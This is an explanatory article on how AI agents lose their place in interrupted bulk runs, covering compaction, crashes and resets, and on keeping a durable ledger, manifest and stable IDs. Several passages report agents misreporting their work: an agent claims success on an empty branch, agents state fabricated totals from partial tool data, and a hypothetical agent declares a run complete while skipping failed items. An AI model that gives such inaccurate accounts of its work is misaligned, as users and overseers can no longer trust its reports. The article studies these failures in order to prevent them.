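# Recording processed items so that an AI agent can resume an interrupted bulk task

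## Bulk runs, interruptions and the record of processed items

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, for example to read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness as a loop that sends a request to the model, carries out any actions specified in the response, returns the results to the model, and repeats until nothing is left to do. The harness also stores the conversation, controls how much of it is sent to the model, and restarts the agent after a failure.

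People sometimes ask agents to perform the same operation on every entry in a long list. A bulk run is one execution of such a task, including any restarts. An item is one unit of the task that can finish or fail on its own, such as one supplier or one file.

A hypothetical company must notify 1,200 suppliers of new payment terms. For each supplier, its AI agent looks up the contract, drafts an individual notice and emails it. Each supplier takes about 20 seconds and 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the whole list takes about 6 hours 40 minutes and 3.6 million tokens. Something will probably interrupt the agent in that time, and it will then have to find out which suppliers it has already processed.

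If the agent misjudges which items have already been processed, it may skip some or repeat others. When it is sending notices to suppliers, for example, some may receive no notice and others may receive two. Which error is worse depends on the task, since a second notice is only embarrassing but a second payment loses money. Neither error appears to be rare. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a study of recorded agent runs, found that when an earlier attempt had demonstrably carried out part of a task, about one in four continuations left a task violation.

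### Why the model's context cannot be the record

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and every tool call with its output. Recent models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context window*. At 3,000 tokens per supplier, the window would be full by supplier 334, and the whole run would fill it more than three times.

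Harnesses handle a full context window by compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. Claude Code does this automatically as the conversation nears the limit, replacing the history with a summary written by the model. It then re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. (A 1,200-line status file exceeds that limit at five tokens a line.) Anthropic's *Jelajahi jendela konteks*, the Indonesian edition of the same guide, says the summary keeps the user's requests, technical concepts, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Full tool outputs disappear, including the mail service's confirmations in the supplier run.

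Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, compacts by default when the context window is 90% full and can first warn the model to save notes, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item not meant for people to read, so nobody can check whether it includes supplier 212.

The old conversation usually still exists on disk, but summarizing it again for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that summarizing an 800,000-token session in 100,000 tokens would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5. So agents carry the compacted version forward, and each later compaction summarizes the output of the previous one.

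An experiment in the same paper closely resembles checking whether an item was processed before a bulk run was interrupted. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Anthropic's compaction service to shorten it. According to the compaction prompt, the only later use would be questions about whether a given address was on the list. They asked 200 of these questions, half about listed addresses and half about others, and ran the whole procedure three times. The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, about the same as guessing. With the full list still in context, it got 2% wrong.

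If the list stands for suppliers already notified, denying a listed address means repeating an item, and affirming an unlisted one means skipping an item. In one repetition the model denied 97% of the listed addresses and affirmed 4% of the unlisted ones; in another it denied 63% and affirmed 48%. The mix of errors varies too much between repetitions to plan around. Even with nothing compacted, the model denied 4% of the listed addresses. At that rate, 24 of 600 notified suppliers would get a second email, though this is a rough estimate because web addresses are harder to keep apart than company names.

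The experiment covered only one service, one model and one kind of list, and the supplier run is an easier case because its list is known in advance. If the agent works strictly in order and nothing fails, "done up to 310" is a complete record. Even if finished and unfinished suppliers are mixed irregularly, one bit per supplier is enough. That comes to 300 hexadecimal characters, which fits easily in a summary. But summarisers don't write exact records like these. In all three repetitions, the model described the general character of the list instead. Better instructions may help, although the experiment's prompt already included the right one. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a custom prompt when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

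Summaries also add information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that, with one widely used summariser, 67.7% of the pending work in the summaries had no source in the tool results, and 29 of 35 failed runs traced back to an action that carried out a specific summary entry. An unsourced entry isn't necessarily wrong, because the model can legitimately make its own plans, but after compaction the agent can't tell those plans from established facts. If a summary wrongly listed suppliers 290 to 310 as still to do, an agent that followed it would send 21 notices again.

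Progress survives compaction much better when it is stored outside the context. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run of each task partway, had one of twelve models compact the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best compacting model. In web research, where the findings exist only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, where finished work is saved in files, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points.

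Chen and colleagues also ran the programming tasks without giving the agent any history or summary. The agent solved 71.9% of them when it started from the files as they stood at the three-quarter point, and 15.6% when it started from the untouched files. The losses look larger than they would be in practice because the compaction was severe and the agent got only as many further actions as the original run had needed. Redoing lost work often used up that allowance. A bulk run usually has no such tight limit, so the agent finishes the repeated work and emails the supplier a second time.

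### What each interruption destroys

Compaction is only one of four ways in which a bulk run loses its place. In the invented run each of them strikes once.

| Interruption | Where it strikes | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed-out call | Supplier 140, after 47 minutes | The process and the whole context | The answer to one call: did the email go out? |
| Compaction | After supplier 310, at 1 h 43 min | The process, all files, a summary | The exact account of who has received a notice |
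| Process crash | During supplier 612, at 3 h 24 min | Whatever had reached the disk, and every email already sent | The program's memory and the reply to the call under way; also the context, unless the harness had saved it |
| Context reset | After supplier 915, at 5 h 5 min | Files and outside systems | The entire conversation, as far as the model is concerned |

A timed-out call is the least disruptive interruption. The harness stops waiting for the mail service, but the agent keeps running with its context intact, and the only thing it doesn't know is whether that call succeeded. A crash is a different problem, and *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) distinguishes the two experimentally. After a brief interruption, an agent recovered if it could resume the same call under the same identity. After the process was lost, it recovered only if someone had stored its state outside that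 process. Removing the mechanism that fitted the failure reduced recovery by the maximum the scale allowed. The result was this clear because the researchers built the failures to match the mechanisms, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't show how often either mechanism works in practice. It is still a good reason not to handle every interruption by simply trying again.

The crash at supplier 612 happens after the mail service has accepted the notice but before the process can store the reply. No harness can fully close this gap. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness that logs every action before it happens, acknowledges that an effect on the world and the record of its result are still separate operations, so a crash can happen between them. In the example, the harness had not saved the conversation either, so the agent restarts with an empty context.

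Compaction is the hardest of the four to notice. The agent keeps working, with no error and in the same confident tone, but with a worse account of what it has done. How much worse is hard to predict. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows.

A context reset means starting a new session with an empty context and only what someone saved outside the old one. People do this deliberately as an alternative to compaction. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* describes compaction as "lossy" but says it takes no effort, whereas with a reset the user writes down what matters and knows exactly what carries over. The same post notes that models get worse as their context fills, so the model writes its automatic summary when it performs worst. For a bulk run, a reset has the further advantage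 that nobody mistakes an empty context for a complete record, but it works only if the record of processed items is saved elsewhere.

### A saved conversation, a progress file and a ledger

"Saved progress" can mean three different things. One is a saved conversation, which is the transcript on disk. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file as it works, and can reopen the session from that file. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI similarly rebuilds a session by replaying a recorded file, and that a hosted platform called Managed Agents resumes from the last event in its log.

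This works well for recovering from a crash, but it doesn't enlarge the context window. The transcript also has one entry per message rather than one per supplier, so finding out whether supplier 212 received a notice requires a search. The harness in *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's own system, allows such searches because it compacts the context at 80% of the window and keeps the old context available as a file. Finding the confirmation answers the question, but finding nothing could mean either that the agent never sent the notice or that the reply was lost in a crash.

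A progress file is a file of notes or statuses that an agent writes for its later sessions. In narrative form, it might read "about 310 notices sent, a few suppliers without a valid address left for later". Such notes can include details that a list of statuses would not, such as why the agent left those suppliers for later and what it has already tried. But they are no good for counting, and an agent reading this example couldn't tell where to continue or which suppliers to come back to. A long file may also not load in full. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own memory file at the start of each session, so at least 1,000 entries in a list of 1,200 suppliers kept there would not be loaded.

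A ledger is a durable record of each item's state, kept outside the model's context. It is stricter than narrative notes because a program can check it. It can be a simple table with one row per supplier, in which the finished, failed and outstanding suppliers must add up to 1,200. A program can then list the outstanding suppliers, which are the remaining work, without a model having to remember or interpret anything. Narrative notes are still worth keeping alongside the ledger to record decisions and approaches that failed.

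### Idempotent actions and the three guarantees

The damage a wrong or missing entry does depends on the action involved. An action is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a supplier's status to "notified" is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, because repeating it delivers another copy.

Ordinary software recovers from a failure by running the failed task again, on the assumption that the task will do the same thing and that repeating it is safe. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that neither assumption holds for agents, because a model that runs a task again produces a different output. If the agent processes supplier 612 twice, the supplier gets two differently worded notices and may ask which one applies. Even saving a draft under a fixed file name, which is idempotent in that it leaves only one file, may change the text.

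Engineers describe what a system promises about repeats with three guarantees:

- **At-most-once**: no item's effect is ever repeated, but some may be missing.
- **At-least-once**: no item's effect is ever missing, but some may be repeated.
- **Exactly-once**: no effect is missing and none is repeated.

After the crash, an agent that sends the notice to supplier 612 again is following at-least-once, and one that moves on to supplier 613 is following at-most-once. Exactly-once would be better than either. *LogAct* (2026) describes how systems such as Temporal and Restate, which keep long business processes running through failures, aim for this by recording the result of every unpredictable step and, after a crash, replaying the recorded results instead of performing the steps again. This works only for steps whose results were recorded. It also requires a sequence of steps fixed in advance,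 but an agent chooses its next step as it goes. The harness has nothing to replay for the one email whose confirmation never arrived. Exactly-once then depends on the mail service recognising the second request as a repeat, for instance by an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to the request.

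## How agents resume from the wrong place

After an interruption, an agent decides where to continue by using whatever record of the earlier work it can find, such as a summary, a checklist, a notes file or a ledger. It can resume from the wrong place if the record is incomplete, out of date or wrong from the start, or if it doesn't open or act on a good record. Any of these five failures could happen after the crash at supplier 612.

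| The record is | Example from the supplier run | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The crash came before anything recorded that the notice to supplier 612 had gone out | Supplier 612 gets a second notice |
| Out of date | The ledger marks 40 drafts as ready, but they were in a temporary folder that the restart deleted | The agent treats 40 unwritten notices as written |
| False | A script printed "sent" for supplier 590 before the mail service rejected the message | Supplier 590 gets nothing |
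| Never read | The ledger is correct, but the new session starts from an old summary | The agent repeats every notice sent since that summary |
| Read and not followed | The agent opens the ledger, sees that supplier 598 failed, and goes on to 613 anyway | Supplier 598 gets nothing |

Most published cases are unverified first-person accounts. The better documented ones come from bug fixes to a coding tool, which include the code change, and from agent runs that researchers recorded.

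### The record is missing

*I Accidentally Spammed My Only Customer 12 Times in 90 Minutes* is by Patrick, who claims to be an AI agent that runs a small subscription business. A scheduler started a new session about every 30 minutes. When the only paying customer couldn't log in, one session emailed him an explanation and offered a fix. It recorded the login problem in a state file that all sessions shared, but didn't record the email. The login stayed broken, so each later session found the problem, saw no sign that anyone had dealt with it, and emailed the customer again, until he asked for the emails to stop.

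Nobody has verified this story, and its numbers don't fit together, because a session every 30 minutes would produce three or four emails in 90 minutes. But the mechanism is plausible. According to Patrick, the file tracked what the agent had observed but not what it had done. The supplier run would have the same weakness if the agent chose its next supplier from the companies that hadn't yet confirmed the new terms, since hardly any will confirm within the hour. Patrick now checks the mail service's history before writing to a customer, and skips the email if one went to the same address in the past 24 hours. This check would have prevented most of the repeats, but it also blocks a different, necessary message during those 24 hours and lets the same message through again afterward.

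A program can also miss an existing entry because it looks for it under the wrong name. After each compaction, one coding tool automatically sent its agent a message to continue, sometimes more than once. The developers added a guard that recorded the ID of each summary it had already followed with a "continue", which reduced the duplicates but didn't eliminate them. ammar-agent (2025), the account that submitted the next repair, traced the remaining ones to duplicated completion signals, for example after a reconnection. These could make the tool create two summaries with different IDs for one compaction, so the guard treated the second as a new case. The repair stored the ID of the request that had started the compaction, which is the same for all of its summaries.

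The same tool had a similar bug two months later. A guard against compacting twice in a row stored the ID of the message then being written, but compaction starts a new message, so the stored ID never matched. ammar-agent replaced the ID with a flag that resets only once the context has shrunk. In the supplier run, the ledger should therefore identify each entry by supplier number. If it used the email's ID, a retry would create a new email with a new ID, and the lookup would find nothing.

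Summaries lose entries too. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also share a first name. The agent had only three candidates. It had partly checked Tom and had not yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent went on to Declan and never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. In the paper's tests, which covered programming and web research, omissions like this accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused.

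When an agent loses its record of finished work, sometimes only the user can restore it. In *Stop Claude Code from Lobotomizing Itself Mid-Task*, Paterson writes that Claude Code compacted the conversation just after he had explained which parts of a program were finished. It then proposed changing a file he had finished an hour earlier, and he had to explain the whole task again. This account is also unverified.

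### The record is out of date

A developer's account, *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, describes a checklist that was accurate when the agent wrote it. The developer's tool gave each programming task its own working copy of the code and told the agent not to commit changes (save them to the project's history) until the tests passed. One agent reached its turn limit with most of the checklist ticked off but no tests written, so it had committed nothing. The tool then deleted the working copy, including the uncommitted work.

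When the developer resumed the task, the new agent received a clean working copy and the old checklist. It postponed step 7, ticked off step 8 and reported success after seven turns. A code review then found that the branch meant to hold the new feature contained no changes.

This is a first-person account too, and some of the evidence is gone because the resumed task reused the original's ID and overwrote its logs. The developer has since changed the tool to commit unfinished work when a task fails, keep the working copy, and give each attempt its own ID. It also instructs a resumed agent to compare the checklist with the branch before doing anything else. That comparison alone would have caught the error, though the agent would still have had to redo the work. The check is easy with code, because the branch contains what the agent has written, but harder with email, because an agent can't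 tell from a folder of drafts which emails have been sent.

A stale record can also make an agent return to old tasks. In a forum thread about the coding service Replit, *Agent keeps checking on old tasks*, one user complains that the agent gets halfway through a series of tasks, then abandons it and starts on "Tasks 1-3", which had been redundant for months. Another user found that starting a new chat helped. That suggests the old tasks came from the conversation rather than a saved list, but nobody in the thread established the source.

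### The record is false

If a command runs too long, the system may kill it, but any output already printed stays in the conversation. In *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, Tamba (2026) reports that Claude Code's compaction summaries recorded such partial output as confirmed results, which Claude Code then accepted in later sessions without checking.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), an article that shares the paper's main title and explains it to users of OpenAI's Codex, describes one instance. Two rounds of a long job appeared in the terminal to have completed, and the summary recorded them as successful, but the output file contained no successful entries and eleven errors from a server that had rejected the requests. A later session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited the false confirmation from one running Opus 4.7. Tamba reports four instances from a single 48-hour workflow and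 makes no claim about how common they are.

The agent saw real lines on the screen and treated them as proof that the results had reached the disk. A script that works through suppliers in batches can lead to the same mistake if it prints "notifying supplier 590" before the mail service has answered. The article recommends a small program that intercepts the output of any killed command and replaces it with a warning. This keeps the agent from seeing the misleading lines, but only if the command was killed. A command can also finish normally after writing only half its results, so the article recommends that the agent check the output file too.

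A summary can misstate the task as well as the progress. In another run from *Slipstream*, an agent had to remove certain calls from one file and keep them in a second. After it finished the first file, compaction changed the instruction to removing the calls everywhere. The agent did so and broke the program.

### The agent never reads the record

In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, SHINTARO reports that during long programming tasks, Codex would often respond to an automatic compaction by continuing from its standing instructions alone, repeating finished work or starting from a wrong assumption. Everything it needed was still in the project's files. When SHINTARO asked it to review the files and the earlier work, it reconstructed the state correctly and continued. The post is a user's unverified report on OpenAI's forum, without logs or a count of how often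 this happened.

SHINTARO's workaround is a standing instruction to inspect the files whenever the history seems incomplete. The wording deliberately avoids "after compaction" because the agent may not detect that compaction has happened. But the agent still has to notice that something is missing, and a fluent summary shows few signs of a gap. With an unconditional rule, such as reading the ledger before every batch of suppliers, the agent doesn't have to judge whether the history is complete.

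Such a rule must survive compaction, and in Claude Code that depends on where the user puts it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the harness reloads the instruction file in the project's main folder from disk after a compaction. Instruction files in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain files, return only when the agent next touches a matching file. If the rule "read the ledger first" is in the same subfolder as the ledger, the agent gets the rule back only after it has opened the ledger.

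### The agent reads the record and does not follow it

The agent with the empty branch made a second error. It read in its checklist that step 7 was open, which was correct, but put the step off for reasons the developer never worked out. An agent working through a list of 1,200 suppliers would make the equivalent error if it saw a failed supplier in the ledger, decided to come back later, and then reported that the run was complete.

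It is hard to tell from such accounts how often agents ignore instructions that are already in their context. Paterson guesses that Claude Code follows his written rule about a planning template about 70% of the time. He now has a script insert the template into the conversation when planning begins, and says that this raises the figure to 100%. The script guarantees that the model receives the template, but not that the model follows it. *What Survives Good Context* (2026), a practitioner's report on a multi-agent system in daily use, says the dominant failure in that system is that the agent has loaded a rule but doesn't apply it when it matters. The report draws on a log of roughly 1,900 failures, but they all come from the operator's own system and were classified by the operator.

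### What the experiments measured

The cases can't show how often any of this happens, and experiments on compaction give only a partial answer. One difficulty, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, is that a task may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, by Min and Chen, went furthest in tracing the causes of failures. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps and users, while a widely used summariser compacted the history. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. They excluded nine because the benchmark's own solution was faulty, and traced the other 35 from the failed check back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of the 35, that action carried out an entry in the summary. No tool output supported the entry in 22 of these runs, a tool output contradicted it in 3, and the entry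 had support in the remaining 4.

The 3 contradicted entries most closely resemble a false ledger in a bulk run, because they misstated what had happened. In a larger group of 15 runs, a summary changed the meaning of an instruction. One user had asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. A summary could similarly shorten "notify the suppliers whose contracts allow the change" to "notify the suppliers".

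Summaries were much more reliable about names and numbers. At most 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 86.1% of the entries on what the user was still waiting for. So a summary will probably reproduce a supplier number correctly but may still be wrong about what to do with it. Correcting a summary once doesn't help for long. Only about a fifth of the unsupported entries about decisions and open work reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four such entries.

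The summaries may not have caused all 29 failures, since the agent might have misread the same instructions without them. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same model failed 15.9% of the time with its full history and 23.2% with summaries. If the two sets are similar, roughly two thirds of the failures would have happened without the summaries. Still, the summaries caused some of the failures. When Min and Chen removed the unsupported entries, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, across two benchmarks and two models.

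Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries produced by compaction in failed CompAct-Bench runs with the original histories. When the summary had omitted something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than in the other failed runs. Summaries that presented an open question as settled were more common in runs that stopped too early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their allowance of actions (46.0%). Roughly, agents repeat work when information is missing and skip work when it is false, though summaries that didn't keep track of progress were also more common in the runs that stopped early.

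The benchmark's 25 office tasks look most like a bulk run, with files, tools and histories averaging about 123,000 tokens. They also had the worst results, with the twelve compacting models preserving success in 8% to 56% of cases, or 32% on average. Because the sample is small and comes from a company's internal test suite, it is weaker evidence than the programming and research results.

*Slipstream* tests a way to catch a bad summary before the agent depends on it. The agent keeps working from its full history while another model call writes the summary. A judge compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime. If the summary lacks something those steps relied on, the judge has it corrected. With two fairly small models, this method improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. It works because errors tend to show up quickly. In web research,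 97% of them affected the next step, and in programming, 88% did so within three steps.

In a long list, later steps probably won't reveal an error in the agent's summary of earlier ones. Suppose a summary written after supplier 310 wrongly omits supplier 212 from the failed ones. The next three steps concern suppliers 311, 312 and 313, and none of them depends on 212, so the error will be noticed only at the end of the run, if someone counts the suppliers.

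Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied an earlier step, where a tool returns something wrong and the agent has to notice. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks that use real files, databases and a local web server. They made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways and compared each final answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 such runs, four agents recovered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact 6% to 26% of the time.

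Agents' behavior depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the system denied access to a file, agents reported failure or gave no result 78.1% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data, with no error, agents fabricated results in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents rarely checked the data. In 554 of the 609 runs with incomplete or corrupted data, they repeated the call at most once.

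No agent in this experiment was resuming an interrupted task, and most of the models were small or old, so the exact rates don't carry over. The partial-data result is still worrying for anyone whose agent reads its own ledger. If a query returns only the first 600 of 1,200 rows and all 600 are marked as sent, the agent could easily report that the run is finished. Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% with a monitor that combines a stronger model with checks in code, one of which recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. But recalculating from 600 rows would give the same wrong total, so a program can't catch this error unless it knows that there should be 1,200 rows.

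### Why no compaction method beat the default on three long benchmarks

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less to worry about. They compared five compaction methods within one harness on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours: replicating a research paper, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and training a small language model. No method consistently beat the default, in which the working model summarises its own history. Methods that discarded more, for instance by deleting the model's earlier reasoning or having a smaller model write the summary, lowered some models' paper replication scores by up to 20 points and left others unaffected. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run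 at the lower setting and at most about two at the higher one.

One of the five methods kept the default summary and also saved the complete history to a file, with a note for the agent on where to find it. Scores didn't improve, so having a complete record on disk evidently isn't enough. On the paper-replication tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Part of the conflict with the other studies comes from what each one compared. Salle and colleagues compared compaction methods with one another and at different settings, whereas CompAct-Bench started from tasks that the agent had solved every time without compaction. Comparing methods with one another wouldn't reveal harm that all of them do, including the default. The samples were also small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per task and setting. Gains of the size that *Prune the Summary, Not the History*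 reports could easily go unnoticed in so few runs.

Compaction was also far less aggressive in the three long benchmarks. In the AppWorld experiments, an uncompacted history peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so the researchers had to set a tight limit to trigger compaction. CompAct-Bench set a similarly tight limit. Agents in the three long benchmarks had at least 160,000 tokens to work with and, in most tasks, up to ten hours to recover from a bad summary. Even so, the oldest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on paper replication when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later.

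Other results suggest that the effect on programming is modest and varies with the agent. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tested GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code on a benchmark of terminal tasks. The model solved 73.0% with the usual 200,000-token context and 71.0% when Claude Code's compaction kept the context to about 45,000. A different compaction method reached 76.7% at the smaller size, so a harness's default isn't always the best choice. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction improved GPT-5.4's score on one set of data-analysis tasks by 6.4 points. But in a group of weaker agents that tended to stop early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%.

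Salle and colleagues' own explanation is the most useful one for a bulk run. In their benchmarks, the goal never changes and the agent saves its progress in files, so after a compaction it can reread its code and see how far it has got. On the programming tasks in CompAct-Bench, agents likewise succeeded more often as more of their work was saved to disk.

These benchmarks grade the finished product, so their scores probably hide some of the damage too. An agent that forgets it has written a function and writes it again loses some time but can still get full marks. If an agent forgets that it has notified supplier 212 and does so again, it has made an error that extra time can't fix.

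None of the tasks in these studies involves a long list of similar items that each require an outside action. The closest comparison comes from earlier work, cited by Salle and colleagues, on a compacting agent built on GPT-5. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on finding a few relevant documents, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on almost every line of the input. A supplier run that keeps its status only in the conversation resembles OOLONG-Pairs, because all 1,200 entries matter and none can be inferred from the others. A run with a ledger is more like the programming tasks, provided that the agent or its harness reads the ledger. The comparison is loose because OOLONG-Pairs supplies the whole input at the start, whereas a bulk run builds up its status as it goes.

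Even on the favourable benchmarks, summaries lost constraints that the agent couldn't recover from its files. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and about two were gone by the tenth compaction, although the summariser was explicitly told to include constraints. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues didn't find that losing a rule made agents cheat, since the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

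Bulk tasks often have such exclusions. For example, the user may say at the start that 30 suppliers are in a legal dispute and must not receive the notice. If that instruction exists only in the conversation, a correct list of everyone already notified won't stop a resumed agent from notifying those 30, because they look the same as suppliers it hasn't reached yet.

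## Listing the items and choosing the form of the ledger

Excluded items belong in the manifest, the fixed list of all items a run must cover, which the user or a program makes before work begins. The 30 suppliers in a legal dispute, who should not get the notice, stay in the manifest with the note "skipped: legal dispute". If they were deleted, nobody could later tell an excluded supplier from one that had been dropped by mistake, and the list would no longer add up to 1,200.

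The manifest has to be a saved file or table, not a search that the agent repeats after each restart. A repeated search may return the suppliers in a different order or leave some out, and the agent would have no earlier list to check it against. With a saved list, the work remaining after any interruption is every item in the manifest that hasn't been dealt with yet.

### IDs, duplicates and changes

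Every item needs an ID that stays the same for the whole run, so its position in the list is a poor choice. If someone deletes supplier 87, every later supplier moves up by one, and "done up to 611" now covers a company that has received nothing. Williams (2015) likewise notes in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Text Sequences*, an internet standard for log files, that a reference to the nth log entry is unreliable because a crash can destroy some entries.

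Names and email addresses aren't much better, because companies change their names, and subsidiaries often share a mailbox. The number that the purchasing system already uses, such as S-0612, is a good ID. If the source has no such number, a program can assign one when it makes the manifest, but it must save the number there and reuse it after each restart.

The list must have no duplicates when the run starts. Suppose the export from the purchasing system has 1,236 rows because 36 suppliers have two contracts each. A program that keeps one row per supplier number reduces these to the correct 1,200. But it will miss a company registered under two numbers. The ledger will treat that company as two items, and the company will get two notices without the ledger showing an error. The program can list every email address that occurs more than once, and the user can decide which belong to one company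 and which to two subsidiaries.

Some items change during the run. For these, the manifest should also store a content hash, a short code that a program calculates from the item's content and which changes if the content does. In the supplier run, the program could hash the contract terms and the email address. If the legal department amends supplier 900's contract while the agent is working on supplier 400, the stored hash won't match the new one when the agent reaches supplier 900, and the agent should discard any draft based on the old terms.

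If the amended contract belongs to supplier 212, who already has a notice, the mismatch shows that the notice may be wrong. The user decides whether to send a correction. The hash should cover only what affects the notice, or every new phone number would make an item look changed.

The company may also sign new suppliers during the 6 hours and 40 minutes of the run. The simplest rule is to leave them for a second run. When the first run ends, a program compares the current supplier list with the manifest and lists the suppliers that are not in the manifest for the second run. If the new suppliers can't wait, the program can add them to the end of the manifest and record the new total.

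Without a rule for items added during the run, whether they are processed depends on technical details. Packagist's *lastdragon-ru / lara-asp-eloquent* describes a database tool that processes records in order of ID, and warns that the tool may skip a record added during the run if its ID is lower than the tool's current position. Whether a new supplier gets the notice would then depend on its ID.

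### Why paging through a shrinking list misses half of it

Services usually return long lists in pages, for example 100 records at a time. Suppose the agent has no manifest and works directly from a list in the purchasing system called "suppliers not yet notified". It requests page 1, notifies those 100 suppliers, requests page 2, and so on. Each supplier leaves the list as soon as the agent notifies it.

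| Page requested | Suppliers on the list at that moment | Suppliers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1–100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 201–300 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 401–500 |
| 4 | 900 | 601–700 |
| 5 | 800 | 801–900 |
| 6 | 700 | 1,001–1,100 |
| 7 | 600 | none |

A page number only specifies how many records to skip. For page 2, the service skips the first 100 records on the list. Suppliers 1 to 100 are no longer there, so it skips suppliers 101 to 200. By page 7 it has to skip 600 records, and exactly 600 are left, so it returns an empty page. The agent receives no error message and concludes that it has finished, although it has notified only 600 of the 1,200 suppliers.

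A developer described this problem in *Unusual behavior using Stream.resource/3 while attempting to update records in batches*, a forum thread about the programming language Elixir. The program had to mark 300 records as viewed, in pages of 100, but missed 100 of them. With ten records in pages of two, it missed four. Both results fit the arithmetic above, because the program skips every other page.

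The developer first tried sorting the records, which made no difference. The developer then made the program continue until no unviewed records remained, which was worse because the program never stopped requesting pages past the end of the list. Another user traced the problem to the program changing the same field that it used to select the records. Laravel Daily, a site for web developers, warns against doing this.

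The forum's solution was to request the first page every time. This works if every record leaves the list, but a supplier whose notice fails stays on it. Once this has happened to 100 suppliers, the first page contains only those, and the agent keeps retrying them without reaching anyone else.

Continuing from the last ID, for example by requesting the first 100 suppliers with a number above S-0100, works better than counting records. The database guide Use The Index, Luke calls skipping the number of rows already seen "simply wrong". Laravel's *Database*, the manual for a popular web framework, recommends paging by ID whenever a program updates the records it is reading. Spring's *Class JdbcPagingItemReader* describes a component for batch jobs that uses the same method after a restart, so it can resume even if the records it has finished are no longer there.

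The ID must be unique. *Use The Index, Luke* gives the example of sales sorted by date. If a page ends in the middle of a day, continuing from the next date skips the rest of that day's sales. A list of suppliers sorted by joining date would have the same problem.

Not every service offers this method. Zendesk, a customer-service platform, can continue from the last record only for certain lists, according to its *Understanding the limitations of offset pagination*. With ordinary page numbers, the agent can see a record twice if someone adds records between two requests, or miss one if someone removes records.

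So the agent, or a program acting for it, should read all twelve pages and save the 1,200 IDs before it notifies anyone. That way, its own work can't disturb the list. Other people could still change the list during the few seconds it takes to read, but reading it twice and comparing the IDs would catch most of these changes.

### When the agent sees only part of the list

An agent may not read all twelve pages unless something makes it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. The program shortens any response that is too long for the agent. Long responses were common, exceeding 8,000 tokens in 37% of the calls that listed a project's large work packages and 28% of those that fetched a set of proposed code changes. The agents could have requested the rest, but the logs contain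 no case in which one did.

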